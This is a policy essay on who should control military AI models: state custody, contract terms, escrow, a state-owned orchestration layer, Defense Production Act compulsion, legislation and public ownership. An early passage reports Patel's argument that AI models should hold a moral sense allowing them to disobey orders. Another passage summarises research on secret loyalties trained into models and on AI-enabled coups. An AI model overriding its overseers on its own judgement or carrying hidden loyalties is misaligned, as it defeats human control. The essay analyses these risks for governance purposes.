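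Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to make up 99 per cent of the workforce within 20 years, including soldiers, police and civil servants, according to the recorded version of his essay, *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). He says that success at alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what somebody intends, would produce an army of perfectly obedient machines, so it matters enormously whose intentions they follow. His forecast is bold, but this point holds even if AI makes up a much smaller share of the workforce.

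Patel's best-known example of useful disobedience is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Patel thinks the Soviet Union would probably have retaliated otherwise, but Petrov's superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. Patel also credits the East German border guards with refusing to fire on the night the Berlin Wall opened, but they had no order to fire. An officer facing a growing crowd without clear instructions decided to open the gate.

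Still, in both cases people used their own judgement where an obedient machine might not have. But refusal is an unreliable check. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and other soldiers carried out the massacre.

Amodei has used similar reasoning to defend human involvement in decisions to kill. According to thezvi's *Anthropic and the Department of War*, Amodei said that part of the purpose is the hope that a person would refuse or report an illegal order. Patel would like AI models to have a strong moral sense of their own for the same reason, but he admits that what one person considers virtue, another may consider misalignment. A model that might disobey would alarm a military, and somebody has to decide what the model's morals are.

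At present the developer decides, through training, which orders a military AI can refuse. Patel thinks it would be very dangerous for the government to decide this instead. State custody that included the right to alter the weights would give the government that power, so the same officials would give the orders and determine which ones the AI could refuse.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has published the most detailed work on how this could end in a coup. Its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three dangers. AI systems might be loyal to a leader instead of the law or the institution. Somebody might train a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty could pass to later models as AI does more of the work of building AI. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far better than anybody else's at planning, hacking and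 designing weapons.

State custody would make exclusive access more likely, especially if the best models were secret. It would also make loyalty to one leader more likely if the custodian answered only to the president. It could raise or lower the risk of secret loyalties, because government inspectors might find ones a company had hidden, but secrecy would keep outside researchers from looking for them.

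Supporters of custody can fairly reply that power within the state is divided. The United States has courts, a Congress and inspectors, and early in the atomic age it deliberately kept the bombs away from the generals. Davidson and his co-authors want something similar for AI, with several bodies sharing access and models trained to obey the law. But these checks also depend on people. If Congress's staff can't examine a secret model, or a court learns about it only years later, the checks will have little practical effect.

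### One project or several

How serious these dangers are depends a lot on whether the government has the only copy of the best AI or one of several. If the military had its own models, companies, universities and foreign states would still have theirs. Some proposals go much further and would merge all the leading Western developers into a single project.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) weighs the arguments for a single project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) Such a project could pool money and chips, and it would give spies fewer targets and end the race between western companies. Its effect on the race with China is much harder to predict. It might build such a large lead that America could slow down without losing it, or it might frighten China into speeding up. Bureaucracy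 might also slow the project so much that America lost its lead.

They find it very unclear whether a single project would be better overall. Their tentative guess, in the summary Forethought published, is that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. They would rather work on improving whichever arrangement emerges than on making a single project more likely. They called the piece a rough research note.

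Barnett and Scher compare a national project run by the US government with something like today's arrangement, in which companies develop AI under light regulation.

| Danger | US national project | Companies under light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
| Criminals, terrorists or careless users cause a catastrophe | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
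| Lasting authoritarian rule, or another bad outcome that nobody can reverse | High | Medium |

The paper's ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but their pattern resembles the nuclear record, where states were better at keeping the weapons from private groups than at restraining themselves. The paper rejects both arrangements and calls for governments to prepare for an international halt to frontier development.

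Some people who worry about AI used to ask for more government control and now defend a company against the government. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called this hypocrisy, a charge Wiblin rejects. The two positions seem compatible, because someone can want laws that bind every AI developer without wanting one official to direct them all. *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier hope that the companies would keep some bargaining power even if the government nationalised them, and cites the treatment of Anthropic as a sign that they won't.

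### Private owners could seize power too

A company might also abuse this power, and fewer laws would restrain it. The US Constitution limits what the government may do to citizens, but most of its protections don't bind private companies. Voters can remove a president, whereas Meta's other shareholders can't remove Mark Zuckerberg because he controls a majority of the votes. Two of Forethought's three dangers apply at least as much to a company, because its leaders have access to a new model before anybody else and its engineers are best placed to give the model a secret loyalty.

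The East India Company, a private trading business, conquered much of India with its own army, which was at times larger than Britain's. The British government took over the company's territories in 1858, after a rebellion against its rule. Supporters of state custody could reasonably argue that the government acted a century too late, though Indians had little say under either ruler.

But a company today has much less power than a government. It has no police, prisons or army, and it has competitors. Patel argues that AI adds to whatever power its owner already has, and the state already has a monopoly on violence. For now, the same model would therefore be more dangerous under a lawless government than under a lawless company. That would change if AI itself became a way of exercising force, as Noah Smith and Ben Thompson fear, for example through robot soldiers that a company could command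 remotely.

State custody would not fully remove the danger from companies either, unless the state also trained its own models. If a company had trained a hidden loyalty into a model before delivering it, the model would still be compromised however securely the government stored it.

Dwarkesh Patel rejects both pure private control and pure government control. He puts his hope in political norms, such as the taboo on using nuclear weapons that developed after 1945, and in competition between several centres of power to support those norms. The nuclear comparison is only partly encouraging, because governments that kept the taboo also feared retaliation, and a government that uses AI to watch its own citizens has nothing similar to fear.

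### The Minab school strike

Early in the war with Iran, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir's Maven system had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders do not know whether AI contributed to the mistake, or how much.

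Everyone involved can blame someone else. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026), in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Maven reportedly ran on Claude at the time. Amodei said that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web (June 2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*. That is believable, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude on classified servers, but this lack of access also means that the company that trained Claude can't find out whether it failed.

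An officer who approved the target might say the system presented it as a military site, and the people who maintain the intelligence files might say somebody should have checked. If a commander was approving hundreds of targets a day, the approval may have meant little. If a person did approve the strike, neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented it.

State custody would shorten this chain, because a government that had built the model and the targeting software could not blame a supplier. That is a real advantage of state custody, but the intelligence would still have been out of date. In May 1999, with no private AI model involved, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government blamed a targeting error and outdated maps and databases. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others within a year, although China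 never accepted that the bombing was a mistake.

In the Belgrade case, the government at least published an explanation and named the agency responsible. For Minab, the government controls the systems that hold the intelligence files and any record of what Maven and Claude produced. Owning the model would give the Pentagon no evidence about the strike it cannot already get, and would not require it to publish any.

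## Giving the state control without ownership

A government can gain more say over military AI without taking over a company. It can negotiate particular rights in a contract, build its own software around the companies' models, order a company to supply it, or pass laws on what developers may release and what the armed forces may do. All four options leave ownership with the company, but they differ in how much they change custody, authority over use and release, and the right to alter the model.

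### What a contract can secure

How much control the state gets depends a lot on the type of contract. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that the US government most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software on commercial terms. But the Pentagon's agreements with AI developers seem mostly to be "other transactions", which are flexible deals outside the main federal purchasing rules.

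In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, explains why contract terms matter. Under a standard federal contract, a supplier in a dispute must normally keep working and claim money later. An "other transaction" agreement has no such rule unless the two sides write one in. If the model reaches officers through an integrator such as Palantir, some of the terms may be in a private agreement that the government did not sign.

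The table lists five terms a government might ask for.

| Contract term | What the state gains | What the supplier keeps |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Use authority | Refusals trained into the model |
| Guaranteed continuity | Time to use what it already has | The choice to leave once the notice period ends |
| Hosting on government machines | Physical custody | The original weights and the right to alter them |
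| A copy of the weights in escrow | Physical custody, but only after an agreed event | Full control until that event |
| Inspection and retraining | The right to alter | The know-how for making the next model |

"Any lawful use" gives the military very wide authority because few laws restrict its weapons. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a Substack essay, notes that Congress has banned chemical and biological weapons and occasionally limited mines, but that none of these laws is relevant to AI. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the purchasing for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar clause for them. Its draft would also bar AI systems from refusing to do an analysis because of the supplier's policies.

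OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" in February 2026 and tied the most controversial uses to existing law and Pentagon policy. After a backlash, it added a term against "intentionally" using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

Tillipman doubts that the surveillance term would stop much. The Pentagon interprets the laws that the term refers to, and the word "intentionally" leaves a large gap. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign company's contacts, and the answer includes detailed profiles of 300 Americans. The analyst never set out to watch them, so the Pentagon could argue that the term doesn't apply. If OpenAI disagreed, it could start a dispute that might take months or years, or it could withdraw the technology, but the profiles would already exist.

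OpenAI has said that its real protection is technical. It says its model runs only in the cloud, where the company controls access and monitoring and can update the classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests. If so, OpenAI has more power over a model in use than Anthropic had over Claude on classified servers. This is odd, because the Pentagon justified blacklisting Anthropic partly by citing the danger of interference.

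Tillipman asks which contract term would prevail if OpenAI's safeguards blocked a lawful request. OpenAI's published terms don't settle this, but in a January memorandum Hegseth told the department to use models without such constraints. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

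### Keeping a model running

Claude kept running after the blacklisting because it was hosted on machines the government controlled. But a cloud company usually owns those machines, so the government may only be exchanging one supplier's power for another's. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate's draft of the next defence bill would have the Pentagon prototype secure data centres.

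A continuity clause could require the supplier to give notice before leaving, maintain service during any dispute, and keep fixing security flaws. Replacing Claude took about seven months, so a 90-day notice period would probably be too short. The clause would be weakest in a bankruptcy, because American law often lets a bankrupt company abandon contracts it has not finished performing.

Escrow is meant for that situation. Businesses have long used it for software they depend on but do not own, and it could work for AI as follows:

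1. The developer gives an encrypted copy of the weights to an independent agent, along with the software needed to run them.
2. The agent checks that the copy works.
3. The contract names the events that release it, such as bankruptcy or a sudden end to the service.
4. If one of these happens, the agent hands over the copy and the government's licence to use it begins.
5. The developer deposits each new version, so that the copy doesn't become outdated.

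Escrow would have added little for Claude, since the Pentagon already had working copies. It would be more useful for a model that runs only in the developer's cloud. Agreeing on which events release the weights is hard. If a company cut off the service because it believed the military was breaking a surveillance limit, each side would claim that the other had broken the contract, and the escrow agent would have to wait for a court to rule. Escrow also creates another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

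Rights to inspect and retrain the model would give the state the most control. Inspectors could read the developer's training records and internal test results instead of only testing the finished model from outside. Government engineers could remove the model's refusals or train it on classified data. A developer has good reasons to resist, because its training methods are among its most valuable secrets and it can't vouch for a model that someone else has changed. The government would also need engineers who could retrain the model without making it worse.

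Congress is considering something similar for military purchases in general. According to Field, the House and Senate drafts would both make "government purpose rights" the default. These rights let the government use and modify what it buys, and share it with other contractors for government work, but not sell it commercially. The House draft covers all technical data and software unless a contractor proves an exception, while the Senate draft covers only non-commercial products. A foundation model that the public can also buy would probably fall outside the Senate draft. It is less clear whether the House draft would cover the model's weights.

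Such rights are much easier to get before a purchase than afterwards. About 20 years after the F-35 fighter first flew, the U.S. House of Representatives' latest defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on the technical data the Pentagon needs to maintain the jet.

### What procurement cannot settle

Tillipman's main objection is that contracts are the wrong place to decide how a government may watch its citizens or kill its enemies. A contract binds only its signatories, who can change it in private, and the public may never see it. OpenAI announced its surveillance term on social media after a weekend of criticism, and no legislature debated it.

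*Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that governments should use procurement to govern military AI, because a buyer can turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements before anyone builds the system, whereas a legal review of a finished weapon comes too late to do that.

These views are compatible if lawmakers set the rules and buyers turn them into specifications. The Pentagon may struggle even to write the specifications. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, an article on Hegseth's AI strategy, warns that "any lawful use" shifts risk management to the government just as retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking its purchasing workforce.

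### A state-owned layer around private models

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes another approach, in which the state owns the software around the model that assigns tasks, applies rules, keeps records and authorises action, while private models only do the analysis. Peng Wei works at Southwest University in China and Wesley Shu at the Institute of Energetic Paradigm, which shares its name with their framework.

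One definition of decision sovereignty is the state's authority over six parts of a decision: which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets a task, which version runs, what limits apply, what records exist, and who gives final approval. By this definition, a military could have an officer approve every strike and still lack sovereignty if a supplier determines which options the officer sees.

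Besides open refusal, they worry that a supplier may change a model's behaviour in an update or hide the reason it suppressed an answer. Staff may also get so used to a product's limits that they stop asking for anything else, and the military then follows the supplier's policy out of habit, without anyone having decided that it should.

For a unit looking for mobile missile launchers, their workflow would run like this:

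1. The request enters through an interface the state controls, with images and reports labelled by origin.
2. One or more commercial models examine the material and return a structured answer, such as a location, a type of vehicle, a confidence score and the supporting evidence. They cannot return a command.
3. State-owned software checks the score and the context. It may accept the answer, send the task to another model or pass it to a more senior person.
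4. The state's rules determine whether the answer can go any further. One rule might hold back any target near a school until someone has checked recent images.
5. Human reviewers examine the answer at fixed points.
6. An authorised officer decides whether to act.
7. The system records the model, version, prompt, rules and human decisions, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

Suppose supplier A withdraws and the unit wants to use supplier B's model. Engineers write an adapter that converts B's answers to A's format, then test B on 1,000 recorded cases where the truth is now known. Answers that A gave with 90 per cent confidence were right 90 per cent of the time, but B's answers at that confidence are right only 80 per cent of the time.

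If the rules accept any answer with a score of 90 per cent, changing supplier would raise the error rate at that score from 10 to 20 per cent, even with the same rules. The engineers therefore raise the threshold for B or send its less certain answers to a second model. Once B has security approval, they give it a small share of the work, compare the results and then move the rest. The rules and the officers' screens stay the same.

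The replacement of Claude inside Maven supports part of Wei and Shu's argument, but two models that use the same answer format can still respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers would still have to rewrite prompts. Palantir owns Maven, so the layer that Wei and Shu want in state hands currently belongs to a private company. The government would have to build a replacement, and its record with large software projects is poor.

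The design gives the state more authority over how a model is used and which version it uses, but no right to alter the model or receive the next one. Wei and Shu include "refusal logic" among the things the state should control, which is more than the design can deliver. State-owned software can add limits, but it can't remove a refusal from the weights and can only try another model.

If every supplier trained the same refusal into its models, the unit would have no other commercial model to try. It could fall back on an older copy, an open-weight model or human analysts, but all of these might be slower or less capable. Shared faults would also be harder to notice. If models from two suppliers both mistook ambulances for missile launchers, the matching results would make the mistake more convincing.

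The Pentagon might dislike the design because it would prevent any model's output from directly triggering an attack. This would rule out fully autonomous weapons, which the department's directive allows. Anthropic sets a similar limit, but under this design the state would control the rule and could drop it. No one has shown that the design works. The paper reports no experiment and withholds the internal methods as trade secrets.

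### Ordering a company to supply its model

The Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic probably relied on Title I, which gives the president three main powers, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains:

- to put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders, which agencies do regularly, including for software
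- to make a capable company accept and carry out a contract
- to allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary.

The government used the allocation power to ration metals such as copper during the Korean War but has hardly used it since. Getting priority over other customers would not have helped Hegseth, who already had Claude and objected to the conditions on its use. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers two demands the Pentagon might have made instead.

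The government might have demanded the same Claude without the contractual limits. It would say that this was an existing product on new terms, while Anthropic would say that the limits were part of the product. The regulations normally let a company turn down a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override this. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government, though neither side is certain to win.

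The Pentagon might instead have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its refusals. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly require a company to make something it doesn't ordinarily supply. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical when the executive branch claims vast powers under vague laws. The government's best reply is that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology.

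The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a different and weaker law, so the government would start from a better position against Anthropic. But it would also face the free speech argument that training a model expresses a company's values, so an order to retrain it might force the company to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled this question.

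Compulsion could therefore transfer authority over a model's use to the state, but perhaps not the right to alter the model. Even if the government won in court, it would need Anthropic's researchers to do the retraining, and officials would struggle to tell a half-hearted effort from an honest failure.

Hegseth never carried out the threat. Rozenshtein points out that such a threat can change a company's behaviour without a court ruling on it, but this one didn't change Anthropic's. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts said using the act this way would be unprecedented.

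On 13 March, two weeks after Hegseth's deadline, the administration used Title I against California's wishes. The Energy Department ordered the oil company Sable to give priority to moving oil through a Californian pipeline system, which was soon pumping for the first time in over a decade. California sued Sable for trespass. Sable went to court to establish that the order freed it from state law, the Roosevelt Institute (2026) reports. Because Sable welcomed the order, the case provides little evidence of whether the act can overcome a company's refusal.

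The power may also have lapsed. When Hegseth made his threat, the act's latest extension ran only to September 2026. Officials were still directing the act's funds to energy projects in October, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), but spending can continue after other powers lapse.

In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the free-market Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. Republicans complained of overreach when President Biden used a milder part of the act to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and weights. The power to require reports would still be easier to defend than forced retraining, and it could help with one of the military's real problems by making developers disclose known defects.

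### Thirty days before release

The executive order of June 2026 leaves the decision to release a new model with the company, because its 30-day window for showing the model to officials is voluntary. The government gains time to test the model, warn agencies about it and repair weaknesses in its own systems.

A month of review is long enough to learn something useful, since British and American institutes published their hacking tests of Kimi K3 a week after its announcement. It is probably too short to find a loyalty that somebody has carefully hidden in a model's weights. A reckless developer can also skip the review, even though its models may most need checking.

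How voluntary the window is depends on what happens to a company that declines. Companies don't need a licence that officials could withhold, but officials have already used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. A developer that remembers this may decide that accepting the 30 days is better than risking similar treatment. If so, the government would in practice gain some control over releases that Congress never granted, and companies would have no published standard to meet.

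President Trump also signed a national security memorandum on 5 June. It gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the best models "from multiple vendors" (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons, which he must then review every year. Both orders show how much an administration can change on its own, including the rules meant to restrain it.

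### What Congress has passed and proposed

Rozenshtein and Tillipman both want Congress to set the rules for military AI. A statute would keep authority over how the military uses AI within the state, but move it from the Pentagon to Congress. It would apply whichever company supplies the model, and it wouldn't rely on that company to notice or punish a breach. But restricting how models are used doesn't give the state the ability to build them, so it would remain just as dependent on private companies.

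Congress usually legislates on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The act for fiscal year 2026 mostly requires the Pentagon to report and plan. If the Pentagon waives its directive on autonomous weapons, it must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days and give its reasons in an unclassified notice. A committee of senior officials must report by 31 January 2027 on how to adopt and govern very advanced AI.

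The 2026 act also requires a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework isn't due until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to finish assessing its major systems. Developers will have replaced many of today's models by then. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year. A secret planning tool with 50 users could be far more dangerous than a popular office assistant and still fall outside the required assessments.

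The drafts for fiscal year 2027 went further. The table draws on Field, Basumallik and colleagues and on the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

| Subject | House draft, summer 2026 | Senate draft, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon updates its policy within a year and sets procedures for identifying the responsible commanders | Operators can supervise and stop the system, which keeps records of how it selects targets |
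| Buying AI | A framework for deploying models quickly, and power to ban and remove some AI platforms | Competition between suppliers, no lock-in to one of them, and exclusive government rights over its data |
| Failures | Department-wide reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The Senate draft would also ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. In a separate bill, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the Senate draft does not include that ban.

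The Senate draft includes neither of Anthropic's two limits in anything like its original form. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, with human supervision. On domestic surveillance, the draft is less specific than rival bills from other Democratic senators, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic's case that existing law has fallen behind was stronger on surveillance than on weapons, so a new law would be more useful there, but the draft does less about it.

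Enforcement is another weakness. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to show that autonomous systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Detailed rules may also become outdated. Basumallik and colleagues suggest having them expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to review them but would also give opponents a regular chance to let them lapse.

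In October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging Congress to put robust limits in the 2027 bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The 8 December text comes with a joint explanatory statement, which normally means that House and Senate negotiators have agreed on a compromise. It includes autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and a trial of automated tools for protecting the data in AI systems. Negotiators may have changed or dropped any of the summer's proposals. Until a new act becomes law, the 2026 act and the Pentagon's directive remain the main rules written specifically for these weapons.

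## Public ownership of military AI

A contract or a law can give a government authority over how its forces use an AI model, but neither entitles the government to the next model. To be sure of getting that model, the government would need to own a developer. Public ownership ranges from a few shares in a company to a laboratory that several countries fund together.

### Shares in AI companies

In June 2026 President Trump said he wanted the government to take stakes in the leading AI companies and share the gains with the public. OpenAI had first pitched the idea the year before, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment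 fund. In July OpenAI offered 5 per cent of itself, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. It wanted its competitors to give up similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would, Tom's Hardware reported.

The precedent is Intel, the chipmaker in which the US government took a 9.9 per cent stake for $8.9 billion in August 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), $5.7 billion came from grants Intel had won but not yet received, and the other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. BetaNews reports that the government gave up its rights to recover earlier subsidies or share in Intel's profits. The government also got a five-year option to buy another 5 per cent of Intel if the company's stake in its chip factories falls below 51 per cent.

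The government's Intel shares had risen by nearly 400 per cent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), although other chip stocks rose too. By contrast, the government lost roughly $10 billion on the General Motors shares it took in the 2009 bailout.

But the Intel deal gave the government almost no control. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel's statement that the government will have "no Board representation or other governance or information rights". The government must also vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. If it held 5 per cent of OpenAI on the same terms, it would have no more say over the use of ChatGPT in a war than a passive investor such as a pension fund.

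Even a large stake in a company doesn't automatically give a government authority over how the company's products are used. A shareholder owns part of the company, not its products, and usually influences it by electing directors, who also have duties to the other shareholders. After the 2009 bailout, the US government owned about 60 per cent of General Motors but let its managers run the company. The government had been able to force out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009, more than three months before it owned any shares, because the company needed its loans.

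In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them, and became the company's largest shareholder. It secured the magnets through a separate promise to ensure that everything a new factory made for ten years would have a buyer. Similarly, if the Pentagon owned shares in an AI company, it would still need a contract to use the company's model.

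A "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions regardless of its size, would give the state more control. The government obtained one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of approving its sale to a Japanese company. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the share lets officials veto factory closures and some other business decisions. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop work at an Illinois plant after Lutnick objected. SiliconANGLE says it is unclear whether officials will ask AI companies for golden shares too. A golden share in an AI developer could give the state part of the release authority by letting it veto the release of a new model or the withdrawal of an old one, but the state could not use it to make the company build anything.

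Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to hold shares that carry control. His bill would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half their stock as a one-time tax, though it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call (2026). A press release from his office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, says that a seven-member commission would use the votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Half the votes would be enough to block a company's decisions, perhaps including a decision to refuse a military contract. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that one owner with seats on every board could coordinate companies that ought to compete. The bill forbids such coordination, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the government's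 directors have the same goals.

### Masnick's criticism

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology news site Techdirt, attacks Trump's plan in an article there, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). Much of the article is about hypocrisy. He says investors who called President Biden's mild, mostly voluntary AI policies an attack on the free market have said nothing about a president who wants part of their companies. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether government stakes in the companies are a good idea.

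More seriously, he thinks the companies would be paying Trump to leave them alone, and he asks how the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell. OpenAI made its offer while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. Intel agreed to its deal a few weeks after Trump called for its chief executive to resign. In OpenAI's favour, Sam Altman had suggested the idea long before the government began delaying releases.

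Masnick exaggerates in calling the plan nationalisation, since the government would hold only a 5 per cent stake. The greater danger is that the government would be regulator, customer and part-owner at once. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. It might also find reasons to buy from the companies it had shares in and to blacklist the one that had refused to give it any. A fund with equal stakes in every developer and no contact with the Pentagon would reduce that temptation, but it would give the military no control.

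The plan also lacks a clear legal basis. For its stake in Intel, the administration used money that Congress had set aside for chips, but Axios reports that a deal with AI companies would probably need a new law. Lawfare reports that a Pentagon official at a Senate hearing could not say when the department would explain its authority to take stakes in companies. Senator Jack Reed noted that the Defense Production Act, which the department had apparently relied on before, does not mention equity.

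### A public developer beside the private ones

The government could leave the companies alone and build its own models. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor who directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, argue for this in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They want publicly owned data centres, government-trained models and many more AI experts in government, alongside private industry. Writing in 2024, before the dispute with Anthropic, they foresaw that a contractor might withhold something critical because its leaders disagreed with government policy, and gave Elon Musk's control of Starlink as an example.

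Supporters of public ownership expect a public developer to help even if the military keeps buying from companies. The developer's engineers could judge what suppliers offer, and companies would have a reason to charge less and deliver on time if they knew the government could do the work itself.

The government's existing projects don't amount to this. Sitaraman and Pascal describe three:

- The National AI Research Resource gives academics computing power, but much of it belongs to the companies it might free them from.
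- The Pentagon's own platform for building AI models, launched in 2021, runs on a private cloud, and a contractor built and operated it.
- The Energy Department proposed an AI programme that would use its supercomputers and staff. The president's budget requested $455 million for it, and even that programme would probably have relied on private data centres.

For comparison, Amazon plans to spend about that much every 18 hours in 2026.

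Sitaraman and Pascal would also regulate private chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers like public utilities, requiring them to serve every customer without favouritism, as railways once had to. They mainly want to stop big companies from crushing small ones, but the rule could also affect the argument over vendor vetoes, because a developer that had to serve everyone could not turn the Pentagon away. Depending on how the rule was worded, the developer might still be able to ban mass surveillance if the ban applied to every customer.

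Many people in the industry reply that America needs its largest companies at full strength to stay ahead of China. They often cite Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, where researchers invented the transistor. Sitaraman and Pascal point out that AT&T was tightly regulated, so the example doesn't show what an unregulated monopoly would do. That is a good answer on regulation, but it doesn't show that a government could train a frontier model.

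The paper also overrates the government's security. It says the government is "generally quite good" at guarding dangerous materials and secrets, including cyber weapons, although the NSA had lost control of its EternalBlue exploit seven years earlier.

### The Navy's armour plant

The United States once threatened to build a public factory to get a better price from private military suppliers. From the late 1880s the Navy bought the steel armour for its battleships from Bethlehem and Carnegie, and later also from Midvale. In the 1890s Bethlehem sold armour to Russia for $249 a ton while charging the US government more than twice as much. In 1900 Congress told the Navy to build a factory if it could not get a reasonable price, and the Navy and the companies then reached an agreement.

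The suspicion returned in 1913, when all three companies bid the same price for a new battleship's armour. Josephus Daniels, the navy secretary, asked Congress for a government plant. Bethlehem campaigned against it, offering first to cut its price and then to accept whatever price the Federal Trade Commission thought fair. Congress still authorised $11 million for a plant in August 1916, roughly $330 million in today's money.

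The Navy began building an armour plant at South Charleston, West Virginia, in 1917. The plant had made little armour by 1922, when the great naval powers agreed to stop building most battleships, and the Navy shut it. Private companies ran the plant when it reopened for the Second World War.

The plant never had a fair test. The threat of building it seemed to work, since Bethlehem offered concessions before construction began. But Bethlehem was trying to defeat a bill, and nobody knows whether its low price would have lasted once the threat was gone.

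The threat was also believable because a government could easily carry it out. Making armour was difficult, but the method was well known and changed slowly, and the plant cost less than a single large battleship. A state-owned developer of frontier AI would cost tens of billions of dollars. If it took five years to start work, as the armour plant did, the government's suppliers would have replaced their models several times by then.

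The Pentagon might be more convincing if it threatened to move only its routine work away from private suppliers. A public team that could adapt open-weight models well enough for translation, logistics and routine analysis would give it that option. This would put pressure on suppliers' prices and usage policies, but not on the price of the most capable models, for which the Pentagon has the fewest alternatives.

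### Laboratories that contractors run

America's three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, are government-owned and contractor-operated. The government owns the site and equipment of each, and a contractor employs the staff and runs the laboratory.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Owning the land, buildings, equipment and bomb designs | The federal government |
| Setting the work and paying for it | The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, with money from Congress |
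| Hiring scientists and running the laboratory | At Los Alamos, a partnership of the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research company Battelle; at Sandia, a subsidiary of Honeywell |
| Checking the contractor | Federal officials based at the site, who help to decide its fee |
| Holding the finished weapons | Mostly the armed forces |
| Ordering their use | The president |

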